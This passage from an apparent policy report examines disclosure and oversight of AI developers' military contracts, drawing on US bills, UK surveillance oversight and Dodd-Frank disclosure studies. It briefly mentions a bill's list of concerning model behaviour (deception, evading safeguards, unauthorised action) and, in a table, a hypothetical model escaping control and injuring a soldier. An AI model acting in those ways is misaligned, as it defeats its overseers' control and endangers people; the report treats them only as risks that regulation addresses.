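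"Voluntary" may be the wrong word, since export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models later that month. The Institute for Law & AI calls the result "a de facto licensing regime".

Federal officials may therefore learn a lot about a new model before anyone else does. But they work for the same executive branch that buys the models for military use, and reviewing what a model can do doesn't show how the Pentagon uses it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether a version for classified networks goes through the same review as the public one, or whether Congress receives the results.

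*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors would need security clearances to examine a developer's classified work.

### Lists of the government's own AI

A government can also report its own uses of AI, which avoids relying on developers who can't see what their customers do. The White House budget office requires civilian agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses but exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The public can therefore learn more from these lists about AI in immigration enforcement, which the Department of Homeland Security handles, than about AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

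The Pentagon keeps inventories, but they are secret. Toh and Ayoub cite a report that the Pentagon's unclassified spending alone covered more than 800 AI projects by 2023. If the spending on a project is unclassified, it is hard to see why its name and general purpose could never be listed, though a full list might reveal more than any single entry.

In 2024, President Biden tried to improve national security agencies' internal controls with a national security memorandum, NSM-25. It requires them to keep an inventory of "high-impact" AI uses, such as classifying a person as a terrorist or tracking someone for military action by biometric markers alone, and to assess and test these systems. It doesn't require them to show the inventory to Congress or the public, and it leaves autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive.

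An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. One permitted reason is that a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which could describe almost any rule that slowed an agency down. Toh and Ayoub conclude that, with no compulsory reports to an outside body, the agencies are in effect regulating themselves. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to change the memorandum.

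### What Congress hears

Congress has much stronger rights to information than the public does. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both houses "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services and appropriations committees examine the Pentagon's budget, including its secret programmes, though the Pentagon may disclose the most sensitive ones only to the committees' leaders.

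These duties fall on the government. A developer has no general duty to tell Congress what it has agreed to supply, so the committees depend mostly on what the purchasing agency tells them about a contract.

Recent defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set military policy, have added some reporting requirements on AI. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports to the defence committees, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also had to tell those committees when it waives its directive on such weapons, including the systems covered, the reason and the duration. The act for 2026 has provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One sets up a Pentagon team to develop a common method of assessing models.

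The reports on waivers are useful, but they may miss a lot. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development, and in 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed such a review. In 2023 it declined to confirm whether this was still true. If officials decide that a system doesn't need a review, there is no waiver to report. A model that suggests targets for a human to approve would usually not appear in these reports.

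A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, comes closer to covering the problems that a general-purpose model might cause without firing a weapon. It lists "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evading safeguards or acting without authorisation, when this puts a department's operations, personnel or systems at significant risk.

An individual member of Congress, even one on the Armed Services Committee such as Senator Warren, can ask for the classified-network agreements but can't compel anyone to produce them. A committee can subpoena them, but the majority party decides whether it does. Hashim and colleagues expect many more subpoenas once Democrats, Warren's party, take control of Congress in January 2027.

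Confidential reports to Congress have failed before. For years the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, but their members could not tell the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, and Wyden could not correct him without revealing classified information. Congress ended the programme only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked it to the public.

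### Three bills on frontier AI

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues write that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. In comparing the bills, they mention no special rules for military work.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again excludes lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. But it would require developers to report some incidents that the state laws don't cover, including any theft of a model and any loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. The table compares the rules in four hypothetical cases, leaving aside exceptions for secrecy.

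| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives the Pentagon a substantially modified model that refuses fewer requests | Public report, probably with redactions | Public report, probably with redactions |
| A lawful US strike kills more than 50 people after an officer approves a target that a model suggested | No report | No report |
| A model escapes its operators' control in a military system and injures a soldier | Confidential report to the state | Report to the Commerce Department |
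| Thieves copy the Pentagon's version of a model but harm nobody | No report | Report to the Commerce Department |

Under these rules, a regulator would learn of a dangerous malfunction but not of a model's ordinary use in war, even if that use killed many people. That is a reasonable choice for a product safety law, but it means nobody should count such a law as oversight of military AI.

The July version would also have required the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to assess how they handle catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this body could see unredacted records at any time. The body might come across defence work while examining a model's safeguards, but lawful military use would be outside its task. The same version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. Trahan's revised bill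 no longer overrides stronger state laws.

The other two bills' reach into defence work is less clear. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a model that goes only to the Pentagon may not count as "released", depending on the definition. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Deployment would ordinarily include delivery to the Pentagon, so the evaluators could see a military version that the public never sees. But an exemption like the one in the state laws would stop them from examining much of what the Pentagon did with it.

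### Should the customer do the checking?

Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that these gaps are deliberate and correct. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not the heads of AI companies. The Pentagon has lawyers who advise on strikes, inspectors general who investigate misconduct and commanders whom courts can punish. A missile maker doesn't report to a civilian regulator on where its missiles land. The government also knows how it uses a model, while the developer often doesn't. If developers had to report on their customer, they might start monitoring its operations and could use the threat of a report to influence them.

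This is a strong argument against letting suppliers police the military, but a much weaker one for letting developers report nothing, because telling an overseer what a contract contains does not let a company stop a strike.

It also assumes that the customer checks its own work well. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, reviewed how contractors were following its ethical guidelines for AI. Toh and Ayoub report that contractors tended to leave sensitive information, and even basic details of how their algorithms worked, off the forms. The review found that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check them and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Yet Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so if the Pentagon relies on Anthropic to monitor that use, neither is really checking it.

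Hegseth has since halved the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of 268 major weapons systems, and ended its contractor support. The administration has also cut back efforts across the Pentagon to reduce harm to civilians. Even a well-staffed department would have trouble investigating itself impartially, since its leaders would choose whether to publish findings about their own decisions.

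Letting developers assess themselves is no better. Khlaaf's objection to the companies' advice to the Pentagon applies equally when a regulator accepts a developer's summary of its own military work. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying that democracy suffers when AI companies take over "risk determinations with life-or-death consequences".

It would make more sense to divide the duty to disclose by what each side knows. The developer can report the contract's terms and how it changed the model, and the military can report how it used the model. Both reports should go to someone outside the military chain of command, such as a congressional committee with cleared technical staff. The committee could then compare them, which neither the developer nor the military has much reason to do.

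### Britain's surveillance commissioner

The United Kingdom has an overseer of this kind for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created a commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, to inspect how the intelligence agencies, the police and the defence ministry use powers such as intercepting messages. Judges who work with the commissioner must also approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, except in emergencies.

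The commissioner can demand documents and other information from suppliers as well as from agencies. Telecommunications companies, and others that can be legally required to help with a warrant, must comply and give the commissioner access to their systems. The commissioner must tell people about serious agency errors that caused them significant harm, if telling them is in the public interest. An American affected by a US agency's mistake has no comparable right to hear about it from an independent judge. The commissioner also writes a yearly report, which the prime minister must publish but may censor.

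Even this commissioner depended on an agency's honesty. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had been breaking the rules on storing people's data since about 2014. MI5 didn't tell the commissioner until 2019, and until then judges had approved warrants on the assumption that it was handling the data properly. The commissioner could demand documents, but that was of little use without knowing which ones to ask for. Routine reports from suppliers might have helped, if any supplier had known about the problem.

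The commissioner's remit is also limited to surveillance, so it doesn't cover a model that helps the air force choose targets. The duty to hand over information might not apply to a developer that only sold a model to an intelligence agency and had no part in carrying out warrants. Parliament could extend the duty to such developers without making any contract public.

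## What happened when disclosure was made compulsory in other fields

No law has yet made AI developers publish their defence contracts, so the best evidence of what such a law would do comes from other industries. Much of it concerns the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010. Most of the act regulates finance, but three sections require companies to report to the SEC on dangerous mines, minerals from a war zone and payments to foreign governments. Congress hoped that investors and customers would use the reports to push companies to behave better, and researchers have since tested whether this happened.

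### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. The owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company with a long record of safety violations. Dodd-Frank now requires companies that report to the SEC to include in their reports the safety record of each of their American mines (Posner, 2011, *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding Mining Safety Disclosure Required Under Dodd-Frank*). When an inspector finds miners in imminent danger and orders them out, the company has four business days to tell investors.

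Investors could already look up these records on the federal mine safety regulator's website. The rule only put them in documents that investors were more likely to read. That makes the rule unusually useful to study, because any effect must come from where the information appeared.

Hans Christensen, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues compared mines whose owners report to the SEC, which the disclosure rule covered, with mines whose owners don't. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university's business school, Chicago Booth. The covered mines also became 0.9% less productive. The study included 151 mine owners that report to the SEC, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for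 Social Change*.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The typical share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company had reported it to the SEC.

But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, found that the market did not react to their safety disclosures. Timing may explain the difference, since that study examined periodic reports, which list incidents weeks or months after they happen. If investors ignore those lists, some of the improvement in safety may have had another cause, such as directors having to read their company's record before signing its annual report.

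Listed mining companies also differ from private ones in ways that a comparison can't fully account for. The explosion happened at a listed company, so inspectors and insurers may have pressed other listed companies harder for reasons unrelated to their filings.

Christensen has since warned against treating the result as proof that the rule did good. In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), he argued that companies covered by such a rule will probably avoid the most dangerous mines and leave them to owners that don't report to the SEC. Injuries at listed companies' mines could then fall without any miner's job becoming safer.

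### Conflict minerals

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have long made money from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. The US Dodd-Frank Act requires companies whose products contain these minerals to ask whether they came from Congo or nine neighbouring countries and, in some cases, to investigate further. The Act doesn't ban companies from buying the minerals. Companies filed their first reports under the Act in 2014.

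The rule appears to have changed what companies bought. In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) studied smelters, the plants that melt down ore. Once a smelter has processed the ore, nobody can tell which mine it came from, so auditors certify smelters that use only conflict-free sources. After a smelter was certified, more companies bought from it, directly or through suppliers. Companies were also more likely to switch to certified smelters if many people had downloaded their reports. They may have feared for their reputations, although famous brands attract both more readers and more pressure from campaigners.

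It is much less clear whether the rule reduced violence. Baik and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and counted conflicts in each from 2010 to 2019. They compared squares with and without mines, in countries the rule covered and countries it didn't, before and after reporting began. Conflicts in mining areas of the covered countries fell by about 35% relative to other areas. In eastern Congo, conflicts fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there was weak evidence that they rose around gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace, so armed groups may have moved to it.

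*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, however, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and associated it with a spread of violence, particularly around small, informal gold mines. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and GAO made some adjustments that did not materially change its findings. Three earlier academic studies also found that conflict in eastern Congo worsened after Congress passed the law. Baik and colleagues reply that those studies looked at the wrong years, because companies needed time after 2014 to trace their suppliers.

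Different ways of measuring violence could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a mining district and a farming district each have ten attacks a year, and an armed group then leaves the mines to raid the farms. If attacks fall to eight in the mining district and rise to twelve in the farming district, violence near the mines has fallen by a third relative to the farms, but the total has not changed. The main test by Baik and colleagues also located only large industrial mines, so an area with only informal gold mines would apparently have counted as having no mines. GAO's finding is probably the better guide to whether people in eastern Congo became safer, while the academic study is more useful for learning what companies did.

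Many of the reports contained little information. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports from 2023. Among companies that had investigated their suppliers in detail, an estimated 62% could not determine where their minerals came from. A company can comply with the rule by describing an honest search that found nothing.

Enforcement has also been weak. In 2017, after a court struck down part of the rule on free-speech grounds, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the detailed investigation. The Sentry (2021), a group that investigates the financing of African wars, welcomed the early findings of Baik and colleagues but wrote that both companies' compliance and the SEC's enforcement needed substantial improvement.

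The rule may not survive. In June 2026 the chairman and vice-chairman of the House Financial Services Committee asked President Trump to let the SEC lift or overhaul it, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). They argued that the rule had weakened American access to minerals and helped China gain influence in Central Africa. Dodd-Frank lets the president have the rule revised or waived if national security requires it. A similar clause in a law on military AI would let the president, who commands the armed forces, suspend disclosure of what they were buying.

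### Payments for oil and minerals

Oil and mining companies pay governments for the right to extract resources, and some bribe officials to let them pay less. *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Serafeim and Healy, 2015) found that few companies voluntarily disclosed what they paid governments, and that share prices fell when governments announced compulsory rules. Investors evidently expected the rules to hurt the companies financially.

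Between 2014 and 2017, European countries and Canada began requiring their oil, gas and mining companies to publish a yearly report of their payments to governments, broken down by project, type of payment and the government body that received it. Companies of any size must report once these payments reach 100,000 euros or Canadian dollars a year. The requirement also covers large private companies, which a rule based on securities filings would miss.

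In *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment* (2020), Rauter compared companies that had to disclose their extraction payments with competitors that extracted the same resource in the same country but did not have to report. Payment records published by 13 host countries showed that the reporting companies increased their payments by about 12%. The effect was stronger for companies that campaigners had already targeted and in countries with more corruption.

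Specialist readers may have mattered here. The campaign group Global Witness wrote a handbook on spotting suspiciously low payments in the reports and trained journalists and activists to use it. Reports from the host countries had given only each company's total payments in the country, which can hide the fact that a company paid almost nothing for one oilfield.

Companies that had to report also cut new investment in host countries by 28% relative to those that didn't, and they won fewer licences to drill in Africa. When a competitor not covered by the disclosure rules took over a licence, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points compared with licences that went to covered companies. A host country could therefore collect more from each reporting company but have fewer such companies and less productive wells. Rauter attributes these effects more to the rules covering only some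 companies than to the duty to disclose.

The study's main limitation is its data on host countries. Most of the countries included published their payment records voluntarily, so the most secretive governments are missing, and the figures on wells come from only four African countries. The results on payments and investment are based on much more data than the result on wells.

The United States took longer to adopt a rule of this kind. A court threw out the SEC's first version in 2013, and Congress revoked the second in 2017. The third, from December 2020, lets companies combine payments from different contracts in the same region. SEC commissioner Allison Lee objected in a statement (SEC, 2020) that this would "obscure information crucial to anti-corruption efforts". Judging by how campaigners used the European reports, Lee was probably right that merging the figures would make them much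 less useful.

### Business with Iran

Congress took a stricter approach in 2012, when it added section 13(r) to the Securities Exchange Act. The section requires a listed company to report certain dealings with Iran, and with people or organisations the United States has blocked for terrorism or spreading weapons of mass destruction. The company must describe what it or an affiliate did, give the resulting revenue and profit, and state whether it plans to continue.

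Section 13(r) has no general materiality threshold. Some of the sanctions it refers to set their own minimum amounts, but companies must report many dealings however small they are. In 2013, for example, the investment firm Blackstone reported that an Iranian government delegation had spent a night at a hotel in Nigeria run by Hilton, which Blackstone then owned. The stay brought in about $5,000.

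Some technology companies have had to report contact with an intelligence agency. In March 2021 the US government put Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, on one of the lists that section 13(r) covers. The FSB also handles import paperwork for encryption products, so American companies selling them in Russia began telling their investors about routine permit applications. American law can therefore require a company to publish its dealings with a foreign intelligence service even when they are lawful and bring in no revenue, but no comparable duty covers a company's sales to its own country's agencies.

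A company that reports under section 13(r) also files a separate notice with the SEC, which publishes it and sends it to the president and committees of Congress. The president must then open an investigation into possible sanctions and normally decide within 180 days whether to impose them.

It is hard to tell how much the disclosure itself changed, because the same 2012 law also made American parent companies liable when their foreign subsidiaries broke the Iran sanctions. A company that left Iran may have been more worried about a fine than about disclosing its business there. Section 13(r) is better evidence that companies can comply with a disclosure rule based on the type of customer, without a materiality test, than that such a rule changes their behaviour.

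The SEC withdrew an earlier disclosure tool within a month of putting it on its website in June 2007. The tool listed companies whose annual reports mentioned business in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, which the United States then considered sponsors of terrorism. Companies complained that it didn't show how much business each company did in those countries and that it included some that were winding down their business there. It also singled out companies for being open in their reports. A list that only named AI companies working with the military would have the same faults.

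### Publicity and Pentagon purchasing

Two studies concern defence suppliers directly, although neither tested the publication of a signed contract.

Pentagon officials must usually advertise a planned purchase online if they expect it to cost more than $25,000, unless the advertisement would compromise national security. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2022), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used this threshold as an experiment. Purchases just above it should be much like those just below it, except that they are more likely to be advertised. The economists, one of whom works for the Pentagon, examined contracts between $10,000 and $40,000.

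Advertised contracts attracted about 60% more bids, and the winning price was 6% lower. But they were 7% more likely to run over budget and 8% more likely to finish late. These problems arose mostly with services and other complex purchases. An official who invites a few known companies can leave out one that did poor work last time, even when good work is hard to define in a contract. Advertising reduces that control, because an unknown company can bid low and win.

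The economists estimate that the Pentagon would save about $104 million a year by advertising every simple purchase but only a few complex ones. Adapting an AI model to military planning is complex, so the study gives the Pentagon some reason not to open all such work to any bidder.

The Pentagon study gives much less reason to keep a contract secret after the award than before it. The extra bids came from publicity before the Pentagon chose a supplier. Publishing the terms later can't bring a worse company into a competition that has already ended, though a published price might help competitors bid next time. The contracts in the study were also far smaller than OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which had a ceiling 5,000 times as high as the largest of them.

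Samuels (2020) looked at what government customers demand in private in *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency*. Before awarding a large contract, officials may check a supplier's finances, accounting systems and cost estimates, and they can keep checking afterwards. Samuels expected that companies that improved their internal records for the government would also give investors better information.

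The study used data on more than $7 trillion of federal contracts from 2000 to 2016. It measured the quality of companies' reporting by how often they published forecasts, how soon they announced their results, and how many days their share price didn't move, since a price that rarely moves suggests that little information is reaching investors. When companies began selling to the government, their reporting improved relative to that of similar companies that didn't.

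A big government contract also makes a company's income steadier and easier to forecast, which could produce some of the same results. Samuels partly answers this by showing that the improvement was greater for contracts that brought closer inspection. After Congress set up a board in 1970 to impose uniform cost accounting on defence contractors, their shares also traded more actively relative to others in their industries.

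AI developers probably face less of this inspection. The effect was stronger when the government reimbursed a supplier's costs or bought something unavailable on the open market, whereas AI developers sell businesses much the same models they sell the government. Their 2025 prototype agreements also fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules. And a company can forecast its profits accurately without disclosing how the military uses its software.

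### How companies avoid disclosure

Companies that must disclose information can still object, redact it or write vaguely. Jensen and Thrall (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Sunlight?*, accidentally found a good test of which companies object. They had asked the Texas government for the applications and contracts of companies that the Texas Enterprise Fund had paid to create jobs. State law let each company challenge the release.

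Of the 164 companies, 44 objected. The size of the grant and the number of jobs promised did little to predict which companies objected. Companies that the state had publicly penalised for missing their targets were less likely to object, perhaps because their failure was already public. Those that had quietly renegotiated their contracts were much more likely to object. Many of them had got the state to accept fewer jobs, in one case a day before the deadline.

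Many of the objectors relied on a 2015 case in which Boeing, a defence contractor, persuaded the Texas Supreme Court that companies could block the release of records that would help their competitors. Lockheed Martin, which had received $4 million from the fund, argued that parts of its file were trade secrets. The state legislature narrowed the *Boeing* ruling in 2019.

This is one programme in one state, and a company's objection doesn't prove it had anything to hide. Some lawyers object out of habit. Apple's lawyers, for example, challenged the release of almost everything in its application, including information that was already public. But habit doesn't explain why renegotiated contracts attracted more objections than others.

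The finding matters for AI contracts because the most disputed terms have often been in amendments. OpenAI's classified-network terms came in an amendment of 27 February 2026, and the company announced further surveillance terms three days later. A law that required a developer to publish only its original agreement would not have covered either set of terms. It would also give the developer and the Pentagon a reason to put awkward terms in a later amendment.

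Redaction is easier in securities filings than in Texas. Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out part of a contract it filed with the SEC usually had to apply for permission. Now it can generally redact the text first, and SEC staff may ask for the full version afterwards. The company therefore decides first which terms are immaterial, and investors can't easily dispute that decision because they can't see what was removed.

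Companies can withhold information without redacting anything, by wording their reports vaguely. Baik and colleagues note that a company can report that it was "unable to determine with certainty" where its minerals came from and keep buying them. An AI developer could just as easily write that its customers may include government agencies, some of which may have defence responsibilities. Only a rule that specifies which facts to report can prevent this.

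### Which conditions hold for AI defence work

None of these studies tested AI developers, but the rules that changed companies' behaviour required specific facts that the company knew and could do something about. A mine owner knows how many people were hurt in its mine and can make it safer, and an oil company knows what it paid for a licence. The conflict minerals rule, by contrast, required manufacturers to report on mines several suppliers away, and many couldn't do so.

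The table applies this to the six facts about a defence contract. It leaves aside whether secrecy would prevent publication.

| Fact | Does the developer know it? | Could readers compare developers? | Could the developer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes, by declining the work |
| Customer | Yes for direct sales, not always through a contractor | Yes | Yes, for direct sales |
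| Value | Yes | Yes, if the rule separates the ceiling from money received | Partly |
| Purpose | In outline | Only if the rule sets categories | Partly |
| Limits on use | Yes | Only from the actual wording | Partly, since the Pentagon must agree |
| Actual use | Often not | Rarely | Only through limits it can enforce |

This evidence suggests that requiring developers to disclose would work best for the first three facts and could work for the limits on use. Requiring them to report actual use would probably fail as the conflict minerals rule did, with many developers reporting that they had asked the Pentagon and received no answer.

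Disclosure also needs readers who can act on it, though it doesn't need many. Fund managers reacted to the mining reports and campaigners used the payment reports, while most of the public read neither. AI disclosures would already have some such readers. Journalists at The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts, and Tech Inquiry keeps copies of deleted records. Employees have protested with much less information than a contract would give them.

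Where the information appears matters too. OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command was in a public database for months, and hardly anyone noticed. The mine safety study suggests that repeating such a fact in an annual report would have more effect than leaving it only in the database.

But readers of a mining report agree that injuries are bad, whereas many investors and some employees would be pleased to learn that a developer had won a large defence contract. Publishing these contracts might therefore lead some developers to do less military work and others to advertise it. Disclosure would still help people who want to choose an employer or an investment according to their principles, but these studies give little support to the argument that it would reduce military AI.

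Penalties are a harder condition to meet. The SEC can punish a company for a false filing, and a disclosure under section 13(r) can lead to a sanctions investigation. Supplying one's own armed forces is lawful, so an AI rule could reasonably penalise a developer only for failing to report or reporting falsely. The customer may exert stronger pressure. A developer may lose its contract by annoying the Pentagon, whereas a mine owner doesn't depend on anyone who wants its accidents kept quiet. A compulsory rule would give the developer an excuse for disclosing, but officials could still favour a supplier that the law doesn't cover.

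The oil and mining results show what can happen when a rule covers only some companies. A rule that applied only to companies with listed shares would cover Anthropic, Google and SpaceX but miss OpenAI while it remains private. Woody similarly criticised the mine safety rule for exempting every mine owner that doesn't report to the SEC. Officials who preferred secrecy could move work to a private developer even when its model was worse.

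This should be easier to prevent with defence contracts than with oil. European governments couldn't make a competitor from outside Europe and Canada publish what it paid an African state. The United States government buys the Pentagon's AI, so Congress could write the disclosure duty into the contracts. The duty would then cover every supplier, listed or private, as well as contractors such as Palantir that resell models. It wouldn't cover foreign developers' sales to other armies, but those developers are unlikely to replace American companies on the Pentagon's classified networks.

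Even a rule with full coverage might change what developers agree to without changing what armies do. Manufacturers switched to certified smelters, but GAO found no reduction in violence in eastern Congo. That violence depended on armed groups, which did not read the manufacturers' filings. If developers had to publish their limits on use, they would probably negotiate them more carefully and find it harder to present weak limits as strong. Whether commanders followed those limits would depend on military discipline and on inspectors with access to the records.

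Legislators could also phase in the law so that researchers can test its effects. European countries introduced their payment rules in different years, so Rauter could compare companies that became subject to them at different times. Congress could start with contracts above a certain value and extend the duty to smaller ones two years later. Researchers could then check whether developers that had to publish their terms accepted different limits, lost more staff or won fewer contracts than those not yet covered.

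## Ways to disclose without revealing secrets

Mining and oil companies disliked reporting injuries and payments, but that information was seldom secret. Some facts about military AI are classified, and a developer could break the law by publishing them. Legislators who still want disclosure can ask for a rough figure instead of an exact one, delay publication, or have someone with a security clearance read the contract on everyone else's behalf.

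A hypothetical developer helps to compare these designs. It earns $5 billion a year and has three contracts that a disclosure law might cover:

- Office software for the Pentagon, worth $40 million a year. Nothing about the contract is classified, and its value is in public purchasing records.
- A deployment on the Pentagon's classified networks, worth $150 million a year. The Pentagon has announced the contract, but its value, its purpose and some of its terms are classified.
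- A sale to a reseller, worth $25 million a year. The reseller builds the model into a product for a US intelligence agency, but the developer doesn't know which one.

### Yearly totals and ranges

The simplest rule would require developers to publish their annual revenue from defence and intelligence customers. For example, a developer might report $215 million, or 4.3% of its revenue, without naming any programme. Large defence contractors already publish similar figures.

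With so few contracts, though, readers can work out the secret part by subtraction. The office contract's value is public, so the other two must together bring in $175 million. If the law ignored sales through resellers, the total would be $190 million, and subtracting the office contract would give the exact value of the classified one. The next year's total would also expose the value of any new secret contract.

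Reporting a range solves most of this problem. If the developer reported "$100 million to $250 million", readers could work out only that the two sensitive contracts together bring in $60 million to $210 million. A new $30 million contract would not change the published range. Investors would still learn that the work provides 2% to 5% of revenue, which is probably all they need.

Since 2014, American technology companies have published the number of secret surveillance orders they receive as ranges. These orders require a company to hand over customers' data and usually forbid it to mention the order. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the secret court that oversees this surveillance to let them publish how many orders they received. In January 2014 they reached a settlement with the Justice Department that let them report the numbers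 in wide ranges. Congress put similar but narrower ranges into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The law's current text, reproduced by FindLaw, lets a company choose among four reporting formats.

| Width of range | What the company counts | Period covered | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Each main type of order separately, and the customer accounts or other identifiers targeted | Six months | 180 days for surveillance-court orders, none for the FBI's national security letters |
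| 500 | The same, with slightly less detail | Six months | The same |
| 250 | All orders together, and all identifiers targeted | Six months | None |
| 100 | All orders together, and all identifiers targeted | One year | One year |

A company can report a narrower range if it combines categories, and an even narrower one if it also waits longer. For example, a company that received 80 orders in a year could report "0 to 99" if it combined categories and waited a year.

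The Act also requires a company to leave the first surveillance-court order for a new product out of the two more detailed formats for 540 days, presumably because a sudden change in the figures could warn users that agencies had started watching the product. A developer's first classified contract raises a similar problem, and a disclosure law could use a similar delay.

Twitter wanted to publish more than the ranges allowed. In April 2014 it gave the FBI a draft report with exact figures for the second half of 2013, and the FBI replied that some of them were classified. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to publish and that it had never agreed to the other companies' settlement. It also wanted to say when it had received no orders of a particular kind, which is impossible when every range starts at zero.

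The case lasted more than nine years. A federal trial judge ruled for the government in 2020, and the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in March 2023. The appeals court applied the strictest constitutional test, which the government rarely passes. But it accepted that foreign adversaries could learn from exact figures published over time which services were under surveillance and when surveillance increased. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to read. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. An AI developer that sued for the right to publish the exact value of a classified contract would probably lose too.

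The FREEDOM Act permits companies to report but does not require them to. A disclosure law for AI would need to require developers to report the range and explicitly permit them to publish it even when the exact figure is classified, because the SEC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations otherwise keeps classified information out of filings.

Federal law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the number of surveillance orders every April, with estimates of how many people or other targets they covered, according to the official text on govinfo. Some estimates below 500 appear only as "fewer than 500". The Pentagon could likewise publish a single yearly figure for its spending on classified AI. Because it has at least eight suppliers, the total would show the scale of the work without revealing any one company's share.

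Disclosing totals or ranges doesn't reveal what a developer sold, which is what most critics care about. The hypothetical developer would report the same $215 million if it sold the Pentagon only office software.

### A list of customers, published late

Under this design, a developer sends a regulator the basic facts of each contract soon after signing it. The regulator publishes the customer's name and a broad category of work, such as "logistics" or "intelligence analysis", after a fixed period of perhaps a year. An agency that wants a longer delay has to justify it in writing and renew the request every year, or the entry is published.

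The developer could list the office contract immediately. The Pentagon has already announced the network contract, so its entry would add only the category of work, if that was unclassified. For the third contract, the developer could list the reseller and "a US intelligence agency". Only the reseller or the agency could supply the agency's name, which might stay classified for decades. Under the classification order, officials normally set a document to be declassified within ten years, but they can choose a date up to 25 years away.

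Delaying disclosure does little to protect properly classified facts. It helps more with the mosaic problem, in which an enemy infers secrets by combining harmless details, because a year-old pattern of orders reveals less.

People can act on the list only if it is published soon enough. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements ran for two years. After a one-year delay, an employee who objected to such a contract could still ask to leave the project or resign, but after a two-year delay the contract would already have ended.

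### The terms that limit use

Legislators could instead require developers to publish the clauses that restrict what customers may do. Developers would have to publish the exact wording, because summaries can be misleading. In September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement allowed no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the clause that OpenAI had published in February bars this only where law or policy requires human control.

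To be useful, the published text would need to include:

- the limits themselves and any definitions they rely on;
- who decides whether a particular use breaks them;
- what the developer can do about a breach, such as blocking the use or ending the contract;
- every later amendment to these terms.

The hypothetical developer would probably publish its ordinary usage policy for its office software. It would publish the network contract's limits on surveillance and weapons, with any classified passages blacked out. The reseller contract could be the most revealing. If the developer never required the reseller to pass its limits on to the intelligence agency, the agency may not be bound by them, and readers could find this out without learning which agency it was.

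Even the full wording may not settle what a limit means in practice. Government lawyers might decide in secret that compiling a file on someone from purchased data isn't "surveillance", and the published clause would stay the same. Congress has already dealt with this problem for the surveillance court. The director of national intelligence must review the court's significant opinions for declassification within 180 days and publish as much of them as possible. If an opinion has to stay secret, the government must publish an unclassified summary of how the court interpreted the law. Congress could require the same for the Pentagon's interpretations of the limits in AI contracts. Publishing these would seldom reveal anything about a particular operation.

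### Confidential reports

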